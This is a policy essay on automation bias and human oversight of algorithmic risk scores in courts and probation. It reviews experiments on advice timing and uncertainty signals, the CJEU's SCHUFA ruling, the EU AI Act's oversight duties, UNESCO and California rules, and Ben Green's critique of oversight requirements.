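An official can record a judgment before seeing the score, the reverse of the order in OxRec. Noti and Chen (2022) used this procedure in an experiment on pretrial risk, reported in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*. They asked 1,096 people recruited online to estimate the chance that each of 50 real defendants would break the terms of their release. One group worked without a score. A second group made an estimate, always saw the algorithm's figure, and could then revise their estimate.

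A third group also made an estimate first, but a second program controlled whether they saw the algorithm's figure. It had learned from earlier experiments when the algorithm was likely to be more accurate than the person, and it showed the figure in 37% of cases. The table shows how often participants made each kind of mistake. The last column applies these rates to 100 defendants, of whom 30 break the terms, about the same share as in the data.

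| | Wrongly rated as violators, among those who complied | Missed, among those who violated | Total errors per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 52.6% | 36.3% | 48 |
| Decide first, always see the score | 38.0% | 41.8% | 39 |
| Decide first, see the score only when it is likely to help | 22.9% | 51.4% | 31 |

People who decided first and then saw the score made fewer mistakes than people who never saw it, but they underused it. The algorithm's figure was more accurate than their first estimate in 42% of cases, and they accepted it in only about 30%. Deciding first also didn't stop people from deferring when they shouldn't. In an earlier experiment with the same procedure, people's first estimate was better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and in about a third of these they made it worse after seeing the algorithm's figure. The procedure still produced the best human predictions in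 that experiment. Deciding first seems to reduce use of the tool in general, with no clear sign that people become good at choosing when to use it.

Showing the score selectively produced the fewest errors, 31 per 100 defendants, but predicting that nobody would break the terms would have produced 30. Compared with always showing the score, selective advice avoided nearly 11 false alarms per 100 defendants but missed about three more violators. A court that considers a missed violation more than about four times as bad as a false alarm should therefore prefer to show the score every time. Selective advice also did better than constant advice on Noti and Chen's main measures, which assess the estimated probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

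Using a second program to decide when to show people the algorithm's score did not make them more critical of the scores they saw. They accepted the score 73.5% of the time when it appeared, more than twice as often as people who always saw it. In another group, the program chose at random when to show the score, and people accepted it 68.3% of the time. Most of the increase therefore seems to have come from seeing the score rarely, rather than from seeing it at the right moments. A court using this design would also have to trust the second program to screen out bad advice, and that program made the right choice in 74% of cases.

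McLaughlin and Spiess propose a different rule, which withholds the recommendation in borderline cases. Noti and Chen's program needs the official's first estimate, and what it learned from lay people might not work for judges.

*Showing uncertainty.* Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way of showing uncertainty in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the 2025 trial. All 72 physicians had again received AI training, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic-light color for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the rating.

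The physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because their accuracy improved, they did more than ignore the tool. But the score covers both correct and faulty recommendations, so it cannot by itself show how much of the gain came from resisting the faulty ones. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the case-by-case signal. The case-by-case signal seems more likely to have mattered, because it gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations to doubt.

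A court would struggle to produce such a signal. Three risk instruments run on the same man's record would not give independent estimates, because an error in the record would affect them all. A simpler system could flag missing answers, or warn that few people in the data used to develop the instruments resembled him.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two ways of helping people answer questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One group saw the model's top two answers. Another worked on sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it had got wrong.

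People who worked on sub-questions showed less sign of over-reliance, but they also lost the benefit of the model's correct answers. On questions the model had got right, they were 25.1 points less accurate than people who saw its answers and almost 8 points less accurate than people with no assistance. A procedure like this is attractive where the model is usually wrong, as it was on 76 of these 122 questions, but much less so where it is usually right.

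### From cockpits and clinics to courts

None of these experiments trained judges, parole board members or probation officers and then measured whether they relied on scores more wisely. The evidence from Virginia and the Netherlands is only indirect, because nobody there assigned training at random.

Professional knowledge offers some protection against wrong suggestions. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The second figure was still more than twice the rate for inexperienced radiologists. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay people judged tutoring decisions with an AI's suggested label. When the label was wrong, tutors answered incorrectly 66% of the time and lay people 75.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk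 Estimates* found a much larger advantage for more advanced trainees in breast imaging, but it tested only about 20 residents.

Tutors and radiologists can find evidence in the material in front of them that a suggestion is wrong. Judges have to predict future behaviour, so their experience may protect them less against over-reliance, especially if they rarely find out what happened to the people they sentenced.

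The results from pilots and doctors apply best to the parts of a case that officials can check. An official can compare the convictions on a form with the court record, as the students compared a direction with a gauge. Training that warns officials about commission errors and lets them find some in practice files could plausibly help with this. The same training is much less likely to help a judge decide whether a score of 45% is too high for a particular defendant.

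It is also unclear how long any benefit would last. Skitka's and Bahner's participants took the test within hours of training, while a probation officer may use the same instrument for ten years. The score's influence in Virginia faded in much less time than that, and a warning's influence might fade too.

A probation service could test at modest cost whether training reduces over-reliance on risk scores. It would train a randomly chosen half of its officers, then ask all of them to assess the same closed files. Some files would contain another person's conviction or a miscalculated score, and the rest would be correct. The service would count how many wrong scores each group accepted and how many correct ones it rejected, then repeat the exercise a year later with new files. Without the correct files, the service could mistake officers who distrusted every score for officers who had learned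 to spot errors.

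## The SCHUFA ruling and the legal duty of human oversight

Training is meant to change how officials use a score. European data protection law offers another remedy. If a score determines the outcome in practice, a court can treat the score itself as the decision, even if a person signed the order. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) established this on 7 December 2023 in a case about a refused loan.

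### The refused loan

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells banks information about people's creditworthiness. Its score estimates the probability that someone will behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. According to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the method places a person in a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that she will behave as its members did. Courts make the same inference from group to individual when they use Static-99R.

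A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and erase entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to intervene, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

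The question concerned Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, legislation authorises them with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents.

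The CJEU held that the score met every condition of Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation, and everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the consumer's score was too low.

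Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling rests on this finding of fact. The CJEU did not decide that every score is a decision, or set a percentage above which a bank or official "draws strongly" on one.

The court's other main argument was that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its formula, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain the formula but generally doesn't know it. Treating the score as a decision puts the duty on the company that can fulfil it. It also makes such scoring unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, whether or not anybody complains.

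### A score in front of a judge

A defendant can face the same gap when a probation service or police force calculates a risk score and a judge acts on it, because both may be unable or unwilling to explain the score. But the ruling is harder to apply to a judge than to a bank.

The GDPR covers immigration authorities and civil and administrative courts, but a separate directive covers the authorities that prosecute offences and carry out sentences. Article 11 of that directive similarly bans solely automated decisions. A court could plausibly extend the SCHUFA reasoning to Article 11, although the CJEU was interpreting only the GDPR.

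A government could also argue that the score was not solely automated. A Spanish officer answers 39 questions before VioGén calculates a rating, and some of the answers require judgment. That argument seems weak, because the software still turns the answers into a rating by itself. The argument is much stronger for Static-99R, which an evaluator can add up by hand. Article 22 would probably not apply to a score calculated this way, though a judge may defer to it just as much.

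The hardest question is whether the judge draws strongly on the score. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants and a judge detains 95 of them, a pattern that resembles the banks' behaviour. If the judge would have detained 90 of them anyway, the recommendation added only five detentions. A second judge detains 60 of the 100 but would have detained only 30 without the tool. The recommendation added 30 detentions, even though this judge follows it far less often than the banks followed the score. A court that looks only at the agreement rate, meaning how often decisions match the score, could object to the first judge and clear the second, although the second relied more on the tool.

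The Dane County commissioner would probably pass by either measure, since he often decided against the recommendation. If European law applied to ICE officers, they would have more trouble passing, because they virtually never overrode a recommendation to detain.

If a judge draws strongly on a score, legislation has to authorise the scoring and provide safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. But human intervention may not solve the problem. The score counts as a decision because the judge was following it, and a second official who sees the same score may follow it too.

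### Austrian jobseekers and a phone contract

Two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied it to a public authority. The Austrian employment service had developed a system that sorted jobseekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work. The group was meant to guide what support a person received, but an adviser could change the grouping. The data protection authority had prohibited the system in 2020, and a lower court had lifted the prohibition because advisers had the final say.

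The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside. It held that the advisers' formal power to decide was not enough, and that the lower court had to examine how far the calculated chances would determine what advisers did. This brings the law close to the idea of a de facto decision. Such an examination also requires evidence that courts rarely have. In this case there was little practice to examine because the employment service had only tested the system.

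In February 2025 the CJEU clarified in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what people can learn about such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used the personal data to reach its result. Giving the customer a complicated formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. The man who scored 6 on Static-99R, for instance, could learn that he would have been rated "moderate-high" instead of "high" if he had been 35.

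A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests. Eric Loomis had no such option in Wisconsin, where the court ruled that a score may not be the deciding factor but let Northpointe keep its formula secret.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on makers and users of AI systems, whether or not anyone contests a particular decision. Article 5 bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

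A system that singled out a man as a likely burglar from his age, income and address alone would therefore be illegal. A reoffending score that uses his convictions, and that an officer considers alongside other evidence, would usually be legal but regulated as "high-risk". As in Article 22, much depends on the word "solely", so adding a person's assessment can help to make a system lawful, even if the person contributes little in practice.

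High-risk uses also include assessing the risks posed by migrants and helping judges interpret facts and apply the law. A system can be exempt from the high-risk category if it performs only a minor or preparatory task, but not if it profiles people. The maker of a risk score therefore cannot avoid the rules by calling the score preparation for a judge's decision, an argument the CJEU also rejected in the SCHUFA case.

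Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Article 26 requires the agencies that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

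Some of these requirements address real failures. An ICE officer whose supervisor overrules every release has no effective authority to override the tool. Spain's rule that officers may raise a VioGén rating but never lower it would also fit awkwardly with Article 14, if VioGén counts as AI. The part about automation bias is weaker, because experiments on training suggest that being aware of the bias only partly leads people to notice errors.

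Article 4 covers staff more generally, and originally obliged organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened this to a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". An organisation no longer has to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The stated reasons are that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular, but these hardly apply to prison services. A probation service could probably comply by running a course, without checking whether officers had become better at spotting wrong scores.

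The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| Weakened duty on AI literacy | 27 July 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses in justice, policing and migration, including Articles 14 and 26 | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
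| The same rules for high-risk systems already on the market or in use by December 2027, if meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |

The last row may unfortunately encourage agencies to keep old instruments. An agency that rebuilds one after December 2027 has to comply at once, while an agency that leaves it alone can wait until 2030. The delay also covers copies of an existing model if the design stays the same, so a court could adopt an old tool in 2028 and still have two years to comply.

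### Is a points scale AI?

All these duties apply only to AI systems, which the Act defines as systems that operate with some autonomy, infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, and "may" adapt after deployment. The word "may" suggests that adapting is optional, so Martínez Garay's point that VioGén and RisCanvi do not adapt is not enough to exclude them from the definition.

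A better argument for excluding them is that the software makes no inferences. Once the designers have fixed the weights, it only adds up points, as a clerk could. European Commission guidelines from 2025 exclude basic data processing and simple prediction systems. But most of their examples are forecasts that repeat a past average, which is much cruder than a formula with a dozen weighted factors.

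On the other hand, the designers of many instruments derived the weights from data by regression, which textbooks treat as a basic form of machine learning. The 2026 regulation also contains a list of AI technologies for the bodies that certify systems, which includes rule-based expert systems and machine learning on structured data. The list does not change the definition, but it shows that lawmakers were not thinking only of chatbots. OxRec, whose fixed weights came from a regression on Swedish data, could fall inside or outside the definition.

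The outcome matters because most risk instruments are simple formulas. If these are not AI, Article 14 will not apply to them, although the ban on solely automated decisions still can, because it covers automated processing whether or not AI is involved. The broader reading, which counts simple formulas as AI, fits the purpose of Article 14 better. A judge who reads "high" on a report cannot tell whether a neural network or a checklist produced it, and has the same reasons to defer to either.

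### What UNESCO asks of judges

UNESCO published non-binding guidelines on the use of AI in courts and tribunals in December 2025. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that they contain 15 principles. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* reports that they keep human judgment at the centre of judicial decisions and are meant as a reference for national rules.

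UNESCO's (2024) earlier consultation draft, which had 13 principles, explains in more detail what this involves. Under the draft, judges should not rely entirely on AI for decisions on the merits of a case, or for procedural decisions that may affect human rights. They should use its output alongside other sources, and stop using a system if they notice it could harm human rights. People should be able to challenge a decision informed by a predictive tool, and to learn what inputs the tool used and how its output contributed to the decision. The Wisconsin court, by contrast, requires judges to give independent reasons for a sentence but not to explain what the score added.

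The draft sets stricter standards for institutions than for individual judges. Institutions should assess a tool's effects on rights before adopting it, allow outside audits, publish information about how judges use it, and suspend it during an investigation if it seems to be doing harm. By this standard, the Dutch probation services should have stopped using OxRec in July 2025, not February 2026. Judges are advised not to rely "entirely" on a tool, but a judge could follow that advice by glancing at the file before adopting the tool's score.

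UNESCO surveyed judicial operators, a term that includes lawyers and prosecutors as well as judges, and found that 44% had used tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training on AI. ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary* reports that the survey received more than 500 responses from 96 countries and was about generative AI. The 9% therefore does not measure how many judges have been trained in risk scores, and nobody seems to have measured that. The survey ended in April 2024, and more courts have probably issued guidance since.

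### California's SB 574

California chose binding rules, but they hardly affect judges. An earlier version of Senate Bill 574 would have required judges to disclose whether they, or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling, had relied on generative AI. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), legislators agreed in summer 2026 to instead have the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, review its existing standard on judges' use of AI every two years. Under that standard, judges should take reasonable steps to check AI output and consider whether to disclose that they used AI in material for the public.

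The final version also dropped the two-year cycle. According to Mondaq's *California SB 574 Would Bar Attorneys From Delegating The Practice Of Law*, the council must revisit the standard but has no deadline, and the bill does not specify what should change. The bill became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 574*, 2026).

From 1 January 2027, arbitrators in California, private decision-makers parties can choose instead of a court, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) adds that lawyers must disclose their use of AI in documents they submit to a court. Lawyers may still not know when a judge has used AI.

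None of this restricts risk scores, because California law defines generative AI as systems that produce synthetic content such as text, images or video, and a bail instrument produces a number. A judge who adopts a bail score without opening the file will therefore not break the law that will bar an arbitrator from letting a chatbot decide part of a contract dispute.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who ran the risk score experiments with Chen, thinks rules like these can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some require that an official keep discretion, and some require the official's involvement to be meaningful.

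Green argues that all of these rules depend on officials recognising when an algorithm is wrong and correcting it, which people mostly cannot do. In experiments, people follow bad advice, reject good advice and introduce biases of their own. The rules therefore provide little protection, but because they appear to provide it, governments can adopt tools that they could not otherwise justify. The rules also shift the blame for a bad outcome from those who chose the tool to the official who was supposed to catch its mistakes.

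The Dutch government's refusal to investigate the effects of OxRec's errors fits this pattern. A person's involvement became a reason not to investigate, even though it had not prevented the errors. In *Loomis*, too, the judge's discretion helped justify using an instrument that nobody had validated in Wisconsin.

Green's claim about what people can do is less certain. The hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many wrong scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues see this as a reason to keep people involved. But those workers could compare the score with other evidence, and such evidence would not have helped Dutch officers find OxRec's swapped formulas. People seem able to catch some errors in a score's inputs, and facts it leaves out, but not faults in the formula itself, so it is unrealistic for a law to rely on the same official to catch both.

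Another reply is that people in the process do more than correct errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list other roles, such as giving reasons, taking responsibility and protecting the dignity of the person concerned. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear him even if a formula would predict his behaviour just as well, though a judge who always follows the score isn't really hearing him. The wish to be heard is a good reason to keep the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge makes the score safe.

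The AI Act requires makers to design for oversight and agencies to provide training and authority, so the responsibility doesn't fall entirely on the official. This meets part of Green's objection. However, Article 14 doesn't expressly require anyone to test real officials with some deliberately wrong scores to show that the oversight works.

Green would require such evidence. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm at all and show that its form of human oversight is likely to work. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopts it. Critics could object that nobody demands this of unaided judges, who also make many mistakes, and that a long trial would delay tools that help. The Dane County trial ran for 30 months without settling whether the PSA improved decisions.

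Those burdens are real, but a test on closed files with deliberate errors would take less effort, and an agency could run it before adopting a tool. Public approval is a less reliable check. Kentucky's elected legislature approved the state's bail recommendation, but its effect on judges still faded, so an agency would also have to repeat its tests after adopting the tool.
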